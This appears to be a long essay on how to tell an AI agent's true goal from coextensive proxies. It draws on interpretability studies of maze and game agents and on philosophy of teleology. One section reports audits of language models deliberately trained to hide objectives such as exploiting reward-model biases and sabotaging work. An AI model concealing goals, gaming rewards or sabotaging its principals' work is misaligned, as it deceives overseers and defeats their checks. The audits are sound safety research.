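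Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. One reason is that each local skill gets less practice as environments are added, while a general strategy is practised in all of them.

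The growing gap in o3 is consistent with this prediction but does not test it, because the checkpoints differed in how long they had trained, not in how varied their training was. A direct test would train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, using the same amount of compute for each copy, and then compare their grader gaps.

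## Does looking inside a system settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Two systems that act alike in every observed situation may still compute their actions differently. Suppose two CoinRun agents have been trained only on levels with the coin at the wall. Both store the positions of the coin and the wall, but one uses the coin's position to choose its moves and the other uses the wall's. They act the same on every level of this kind, but if an experimenter overwrites the stored position of the coin, only the first agent changes course.

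An edit like this can create situations that the outside world cannot, such as an agent that sees the coin in one place when the location in its internal record is different. Access to internals may also offer a way around the impossibility theorem in section 9, which applies to training that cannot distinguish agents that behave identically.

### The maze network's cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent. It examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

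About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes from each image) form 128 grids called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to part of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, inspected the grids by eye, and found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese.

To check whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move there changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore seem to influence the mouse mainly, though not only, through the cheese's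 position. The contrast was smaller when averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, where the swap changed move probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random position and by 0.88% with matching positions.

Editing the channels could also redirect the mouse. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. Mini and colleagues measured how well this worked using the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these are probabilities per step, a mouse at 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the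 network has other ways of registering cheese.

The mouse's choices also followed a pattern. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the square where the routes diverge. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context.

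A mouse with a single goal that gave some value to both cheese and corner, like the agent with weight w in section 5, would also favour nearby cheese. But only the number of steps to the cheese should affect its choice, and the straight-line distance seemed to matter too. This makes a single, efficiently pursued goal less likely, although Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of the number of steps.

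### What later studies found in other networks

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the same network closer to its output, where many channels indicate a direction to move in. These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the top-right region, but often pointed to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The cheese's position is available earlier in the network, so the failure may arise where the network converts positions into directions.

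*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a network that plays a different game, Heist, where the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. In this network, the same channels responded to all four targets, at different strengths. In a maze without locks, the agent collected the blue key first in 93% of runs. After the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in 94%.

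In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found channels that encode which way the network will push a box from each square. The network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the squares where the boxes must go. Finding a plan comes closer to revealing a target than finding the cheese's position does, because a plan includes its destination.

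### Measuring how components respond to training situations

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, look for differences in how a network's weights support the same behaviour. Weights are the adjustable numbers that training sets. A susceptibility measures how one component of the network, such as a layer, would respond if a particular starting state became slightly more common:

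χ_C(s) = −Cov(O_C, G_s − G).

G is the agent's average regret, and G_s is its regret when it always starts in state s. O_C is the extra regret from changing only component C. The covariance is taken over many networks with slightly different weights, and those with low regret count more. A positive value means that making s more common would increase the component's effective complexity, and a negative value means that it would decrease it. Elliott and colleagues also define versions for changes in the reward and in the effects of actions, but their experiments cover only starting states.

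The agents trained in an open 11-by-11 grid. In 60% of rounds the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. During training, they typically moved up or left at random at first, then went to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went to the cheese wherever it was.

At the start of the third phase, the agents performed nearly perfectly from every starting state, but the susceptibilities fell into two clusters, one for the states where going to the corner had already led to the cheese and another for the rest. The behaviour therefore looked like one policy, but its basis inside the network differed between the two groups of states. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network may have kept a simple routine from the second phase and added a more complex one for the other states.

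Their evidence for this history is mixed. Activation edits confirmed that agents were harder to push off course in some directions than in others. But if this unevenness were left over from a corner-seeking phase, it should have been stronger in agents that had gone through the phase. A comparison using slightly different training settings found that it was stronger in agents that had skipped the phase.

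Another experiment showed that susceptibilities can identify situations that matter for later learning. During the first phase, when the policy ignored its input, a few starting states with the cheese next to the top-left corner already stood out in the susceptibilities. When Elliott and colleagues removed those states from training, the share of agents that reached the third phase fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner lowered it only to 89.0%. Developers might use susceptibilities to find training situations that help an agent move from a proxy goal to the intended one. Calculating them was practical here because the grid had few starting states and the researchers could compute regret exactly.

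### Policies that people can read

Developers can train a policy in a readable form instead of interpreting a network after training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents a way to train decision trees, which choose an action through a series of if-then tests, and includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization.

If a decision tree for playing CoinRun tested for gaps and enemies but never for the coin's position, a reader would know before running it on any new level that it would not turn back for a coin. This works only if the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as the coin's position. Marton notes that tree-based models struggle with images and text. A readable rule shows which inputs the agent uses, but by section 8's argument this may still leave open which outcome it acts for.

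### Auditing language models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test methods for finding goals by hiding one in a model and asking others to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed.

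Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Its habits included recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimal places. The model might have learned a list of separate tricks, or it might have learned to do whatever reward models favour. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers left five reward-model biases out of the training that rewarded such habits, although the model had read about them in documents. The training still made the model exploit these five biases more often, which supports the second explanation.

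After further training in concealment, automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal its objective. The researchers learned more from its activations by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model exploited many different biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests that these behaviours share a mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, and the researchers did not test whether an auditor would have recognized what it meant.

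*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
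| Conversation, and a helper that has the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and edits that push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do so helped with some of the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents about it. In one group of these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in that group, the investigator never identified opposition to AI regulation through conversation, but did so 88% of the time with a tool that describes activations in words. For models that had learned from demonstrations, tools that look inside the model made little difference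 on average.

Some tools revealed good evidence that the investigator failed to use. It tried the tools too few times, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognizing its importance. The success rates therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as on how much the internals reveal. They may also be a poor guide to goals that nobody planted, since even among planted goals they varied greatly with the method of planting.

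Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, for another blind audit, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A researcher who read transcripts collected by an automated auditor correctly separated all three from two harmless models, but the auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the saboteurs. The audit used only behavioural evidence, including reasoning in which one model wrote that its hidden goal was sabotage.

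### Information that the system does not use

Researchers often search activations with a probe, a simple program trained to predict some fact from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the system may not use it to choose actions. Similarly, the CoinRun critic's estimates in section 3 peaked at the wall, but the agent ran on past it.

A probe can also be subject to the ambiguity it is meant to resolve. On levels where the coin is always at the wall, a probe trained to report the coin's position could succeed by reading the wall's position instead.

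Testing whether edits have their predicted effects is a good way to address the worry that a network may contain information it does not use. If changing a variable redirects the agent as predicted, and similar changes elsewhere do not, the variable can influence the agent's choices. Mini and colleagues' edits to the cheese channels meet much of this standard. However, an edit may work through a mechanism the network does not normally use. This is a concern in the Heist study, where most of the successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. The study's most convincing test set activations to zero, a normal value, in parts of the maze, and the agent then reliably avoided those parts.

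### One representation for several targets

Causal edits are less helpful when coextensive targets share a representation. If the coin and the wall were always together in training, a network might learn a single variable for "the thing at the end". Editing that variable would redirect the agent whether we called its target the coin or the wall. To find out what activates the variable when the coin and the wall are apart, the experimenter has to test the network on such a level, which is an ordinary distinguishing case.

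Section 3's colour experiments suggest that a system's internals can also fail to distinguish two goals. An agent that detected yellow lines only through the image's green channel would have the same internal response to a green line on a black background as to a yellow one. Editing that response could not show whether it represented yellow or green, because the network does not distinguish the two colours there.

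*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the opposite problem, that one goal can have many internal forms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This result, like the difference between the maze and Heist networks, is evidence against a universal goal detector. It is weaker evidence against finding a goal in one particular network, where researchers can watch activations change and test each guess with an edit.

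### Cheese, or something yellow

Even when an internal variable clearly guides behaviour, researchers still have to work out what it represents. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activation pattern associated with cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The pattern may therefore encode where the cheese is but not how much the mouse values it. Changing the pattern would then resemble moving or removing the cheese, which an experimenter can do without looking inside the system.

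Calling the target "cheese" also goes beyond what the edits show. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow. Raising an activation would send both this mouse and one that recognized cheese to the chosen square. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to show them yellow objects that are not cheese.

The thermostat from section 1 raises the same problem. Suppose an engineer overwrites its stored reading with 23 while the room is at 20 °C, and the furnace stays off. This could be because the thermostat's target is the reading, which is now above its setting, or because its target is the room's temperature and it has false information about the room. The edit proves that the stored number controls the furnace, but not whether that number is the target or only a sign of the room's temperature. That depends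 partly on what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, which section 11 discusses.

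## Is there a fact about which coextensive target is the true one?

In the last example of section 10, a stored number controlled a furnace, and no edit could show whether the number was the thermostat's target or only a sign of the room's temperature. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what, if anything, could decide such a question. They have considered what the system would do in other circumstances, what its inner states represent, and the history that produced it. Some have concluded that the answer depends on the observer.

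### A cat at a mousehole

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) started the modern debate with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which they called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They thought such behaviour generally needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's errors. By this standard, a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, but a clock is not, even though its designer had a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

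Later versions spelled out the behaviour in more detail. As Matthew Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024), Ernest Nagel's version required a system to reach its goal by different routes and to make up for disturbances along the way. Observers can test for both without knowing anything about the system's insides, and the same definition covers missiles, falcons and kidneys.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959, and again in a 1963 book, that these accounts cannot handle failure. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, retells Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. There is no mouse to send back signals and no success to observe, so the crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Failures are too common to set aside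 as exceptions. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a machine that overshoots a moving light by more and more until it loses the light.

The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse or a bird had appeared, which is also the idea behind the tests in section 6. But Tugby argues that a definition built on such statements tends to have counterexamples, or else to become circular or trivial. To take an invented case, suppose that a mouse's squeak would have woken a dog, which would have chased the cat away. The cat would then not have pursued a mouse if one had appeared, although it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something stops the cat from pursuing its goal" would make the definition circular, because the cat's goal is what we were trying to define.

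Philosophers had the same problem defining fragility as a tendency to break when dropped, since a fragile vase packed in foam survives. Many now treat fragility as a real property that explains the breaking, and Tugby explores a similar view of goals. On this view, there is a fact about what the cat is after, even when a dog would have interfered. Observers still have to vary the circumstances to discover that fact, so they gain no new way to tell whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird.

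### Narrowing the interpretations of a thermostat

Dennett is content with the phrase "may be interpreted". He holds that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system to predict it, and that the attribution is justified if it works. *Locality of goals* quotes his discussion of the thermostat. One might credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a room or a boiler. At most, it can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will make A more F, since A could just as well be the water level in the tank from section 1.

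If an engineer gives the thermostat more ways to sense and affect the room, it becomes harder to transfer to a water tank, because the new parts would have no use there. It also becomes more likely to detect and respond to changes in its surroundings. Dennett thinks that enough such additions leave only one interpretation in practice, though "never in principle".

This argument rules out very different rival targets more easily than similar ones. A thermostat with sensors on four walls would not work in a water tank, and if it ignored any reading that disagreed with the other three, sunlight on one casing would not affect its control of the room. But "keep the room at 20 °C" and "keep most of the readings at 20" would still be coextensive until something warmed two or more sensors at once. Adding sensors makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them, which supports Dennett's claim that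 more than one interpretation is always possible in principle.

Shimi's notion of locality (section 1), which is how far one must look to check a goal, gives a rough measure of how close two rival goals are. If that distance includes time as well as space, it also shows how far ahead a goal reaches. Shimi combines locality with AI researcher Evan Hubinger's distinction between goals about a system's surroundings, inputs, outputs and internal state. A robot that only twitches has a goal about its output. If a thermostat's goal were about its input, the goal would be met if someone tampered with the sensor.

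Locality describes how candidate goals differ, but it doesn't show which one a system has, because Shimi starts from a system whose goal is already known. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that how local a goal is depends on circumstances. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is no longer very local if someone moves the room across a continent.

The same commenter argued that no system has goals about its surroundings, since it can check only its own inputs, outputs and internal state. But what a system can check is different from what would satisfy its goal. Parents who want their children to be safe can check only by looking and calling, but a forged reassuring message would not give them what they want. It is much less clear what could make a thermostat's goal the room's temperature rather than the reading.

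### What an inner state is about

One suggestion is that the answer depends on what the thermostat's stored number represents. On the simplest theory, an inner state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem shows what is wrong with this theory. Suppose someone's concept of a horse becomes active when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. If the concept represents whatever activates it, it represents "horse or cow on a dark night", and a person who takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's number would represent "warm room or sunlit sensor", and a number raised by sunlight on the sensor would never be an error.

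Fodor answers by comparing two counterfactuals. If horses did not activate the concept, cows on dark nights would not either, because they activate it only when mistaken for horses. But if the person's night vision improved and cows stopped activating the concept, horses would still activate it. The link with cows depends on the link with horses and not the other way round, so the concept represents horses.

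This is harder to apply to the frog from section 1, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, takes the theory to imply that the frog's response to dark specks depends on its response to flies. That is plausible for evolution, since frogs would not have come to snap at specks if specks had never been flies. Within one frog's life, however, the dependence seems to be reversed. A frog that could no longer see dark specks would ignore flies too, but a frog surrounded only by pellets would still snap at the pellets.

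Fred Dretske's example of magnetic bacteria shows that the dispute can continue even after a test has separated the candidates. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes down towards magnetic north, so bacteria that swim along it reach mud with little oxygen and avoid the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which is deadly to them. A bar magnet can lure them up into that water, which shows that they follow the magnetic field. But their target could still have been either magnetic north, in which case they followed the field correctly, or oxygen-poor water, in which case the magnet made them go the wrong way.

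Larry Wright's distinction between goals and functions removes part of this conflict. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down over the day. Wright concluded from experiments with artificial light that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but that the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha notes that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that a goal and a function can differ in this way.

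Similarly, the bacteria may control their direction in the magnetic field, and do so because this usually leads them to oxygen-poor water. The bar magnet test shows which variable their behaviour follows, but not which benefit explains why the behaviour exists, since that depends on what happened to their ancestors.

### Selection of and selection for

Several philosophers use that history to explain what inner states represent, starting with biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make thumping noises, because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping. According to Justin Garson's survey *Function and Teleology* (2008), some version of this view of function is probably the most widely held among philosophers.

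Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander apply the view to representation. Roughly, the frog's inner state represents whatever its visual mechanism was favoured for detecting. The frog can therefore be mistaken, because a pellet can trigger the state without being what the state is for. But Millikan's version implies that the state represents food, while Neander's is closer to the view that it represents a small, dark, moving thing, which is all the frog's visual system can pick out.

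To decide between such answers, philosophers often use a toy described by Elliott Sober, a cylinder divided into levels by two layers with holes, which are smaller in the lower layer. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When someone shakes the toy, only the small red balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness alone, because only a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes. A small ball would have reached the bottom even if it were yellow, while a large one would not have even if it were red.

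Each size of ball in the toy has its own colour, yet there is a fact about which property the toy selects for. So a process can select for one of two properties that have always occurred together, provided that only one of them affects the result.

In CoinRun, touching the coin triggered the reward and the wall only stood next to it, so training selected for reaching the coin. Yet the trained agents ran past the coin. A defender of the selection view could reply that these agents were malfunctioning, as a frog does when it swallows a pellet. That is a reasonable use of the word "function", but anyone who used it to predict where the agents would go would have been wrong.

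The frog's case is harder because both of the fly's properties affected the result. Its dark, moving shape got it caught, and its nutrients made it worth catching. Some philosophers try to extend Sober's reasoning with two more counterfactuals. If dark specks had usually been pellets, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the mechanism is for detecting flies.

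Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that this reasoning goes too far. If flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did, so by the same argument the frog represents only "something fitness-enhancing". Artiga notes that every other animal would then represent the same thing. Goode and Griffiths concluded that the indeterminacy is real but harmless. An ecologist can say that the frog detects flies, a neuroanatomist that it detects moving dark spots, and a population geneticist that it detects whatever improves fitness.

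Artiga rejects both the original argument and this solution. Sober's comparison changes only the ball, keeping the toy and the outcome the same, whereas the frog comparison changes the fly and then also lets the frog evolve a different detector. The frog comparison would make what frogs now represent depend on irrelevant facts, such as whether other animals with the same nutrients are poisonous or too fast to catch. Artiga also objects that Goode and Griffiths make representation depend on an observer's purposes, when the theory was supposed to explain it in purely natural terms.

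The last objection seems too strong. Each of the three descriptions answers a definite question about causes, and the observer's purposes only determine which question to ask. But Artiga is right that this approach means giving up on finding a single thing the frog represents.

The answer may also depend on how far back one looks. Garson mentions plants of the genus *Dalechampia*, which probably first used resin to deter herbivores and later to reward pollinators. Many philosophers deal with such changes by counting only recent selection.

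Sober's method fails altogether when one property guarantees the other. If a toy let only red balls through, we could not use a red ball with no colour to test whether it was selecting for redness or for having a colour, because no such ball is possible.

### Whether goals are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One reason, which builds on Dennett, is that if successful prediction justifies attributing a goal, several attributions may succeed equally well. A measurement that favours one of them then does not reveal an objective property of the system. Another reason is the problem from section 6 that observers can always describe a mouse's goal in more detail. They can ask, for example, whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it.

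Someone who thinks that counterfactual behaviour fixes an agent's goal has a good reply to most such questions. The mouse has some definite probability of going for cream cheese, or for cheese it must wait for, whether or not anyone ever offers it either. "It wants cheese" is a rough summary of many such facts, but it can still describe something real. A mouse cannot respond to legal ownership, so there is no reason to include ownership in its goal.

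Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become unmanageable when two mice compete for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. But they acknowledge that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

A more serious problem for the counterfactual view is that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not fix its goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for combinations of goals and beliefs that would make these responses optimal. There are usually many, and they can differ greatly. If the responses involve no randomness, one combination that always works is a goal paired with the belief that any deviation from these responses would make success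 impossible.

McGregor and colleagues doubt that this interpretation would often be useful, but their framework gives no reason to prefer another. The planners in section 5 that fit any reward leave a similar freedom of interpretation. Counterfactual behaviour can therefore decide between the coin and the wall only if we also assume something about what the agent believes and how well it chooses. Given those assumptions, the answer depends on the agent rather than the observer. This kind of objectivity is too limited for a goal meter, but it is enough for comparing two named targets.

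Okasha instead looks inside the system for an objective basis for attributing goals. A tadpole growing into a frog, a salmon returning to its native stream and a salamander regrowing a leg work in very different ways. Psychologists have also found that people readily see purpose where there is none. Okasha concludes that people may be projecting goals onto such processes, unless the processes share some internal feature. The best candidate for that feature is an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour.

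Behaviour can be a poor guide to whether such a representation exists. Hunting *Portia* spiders take detours that seem planned, even losing sight of their prey, but experiments show that the spiders choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Okasha's condition may be too strict. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal reliably without representing the goal itself.

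Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives three reasons to deny that goals depend on an observer's interest. If they did, there would have been no goals before there were humans, undiscovered organisms would have none now, and a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl would acquire a goal as soon as somebody cared where it came to rest. These are convincing objections to the view that a goal requires an actual observer. They do not refute the weaker view that a system has a goal if it *would* be useful to treat it as having one, since that can be true of an undiscovered organism.

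### Three reasons why targets coincide

Whether one of two coextensive targets is the true one depends partly on why they coincide. The coin and the wall coincide because of the design of the training levels, and an experimenter can separate them by moving the coin.

Other targets would require different behaviour only in a situation that the laws of nature seem to rule out. Inertial mass is how strongly an object resists being pushed, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Physicists have always found the two to be equal, so a machine that fills packets to one kilogram of gravitational mass also fills them to one kilogram of inertial mass.

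Finally, some targets necessarily coincide. McGregor and colleagues observe that a person could believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The goals "keep seven biscuits in the jar" and "keep a number of biscuits in the jar whose square is 49" are met in exactly the same cases.

The positions have different implications for these three cases:

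| What settles the target | Coin or wall | Gravitational or inertial mass | Seven biscuits, or a number whose square is 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system would do | One of them, given the agent's beliefs and skill | One of them only if we can say what would happen under different laws of physics | Nothing to settle, since no possible jar separates them |
| Which interpretation predicts best (Dennett) | Whichever predicts the agent's moves once the coin has moved | Both work equally well | Both work equally well, unless one better predicts mistakes |
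| What selection or training favoured | The coin, even if the agent ignores it | Whichever mass made the difference | Selection cannot favour one over the other |
| What an inner state represents | Whichever one the state guiding the agent represents | Possibly just one | Possibly just one, though the same jars satisfy both |
| Nothing objective (Rajcic and Søgaard) | The answer is relative to a model of the agent, though some models predict better | No fact beyond the choice of model | No fact beyond the choice of description |

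There can be a fact about which property causes the machine's behaviour even when no test could separate the targets. If the machine weighs packets on a spring scale, gravitational mass moves the scale, just as size determines which balls pass through the holes in Sober's toy. Taking the machine into orbit would reveal its dependence on gravity, but the scale would then read zero and the machine would miss both targets. It is doubtful that this causal role makes gravitational mass the machine's true target. The scale is how the machine measures a packet, and a customer who wanted a kilogram of flour would not care which mass it had measured.

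A false belief can distinguish the two biscuit goals, although no jar can. Suppose a robot has been told that eight squared is 49. If it stores its goal as seven biscuits, it will still put seven in the jar, but if it stores its goal as the number of biscuits whose square is 49, it may put in eight. McGregor and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors, and differences in how long an agent takes, requires an account of how the agent processes information as well as what it is trying to bring about. Similarly, Rajcic and Søgaard's astronaut, who is travelling to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus, might ignore a warning to stay away from Venus. If she knew that the two were the same planet, she would see that the warning applied to her destination, whichever name it used, and there would be no further question about which of the two she was trying to reach.
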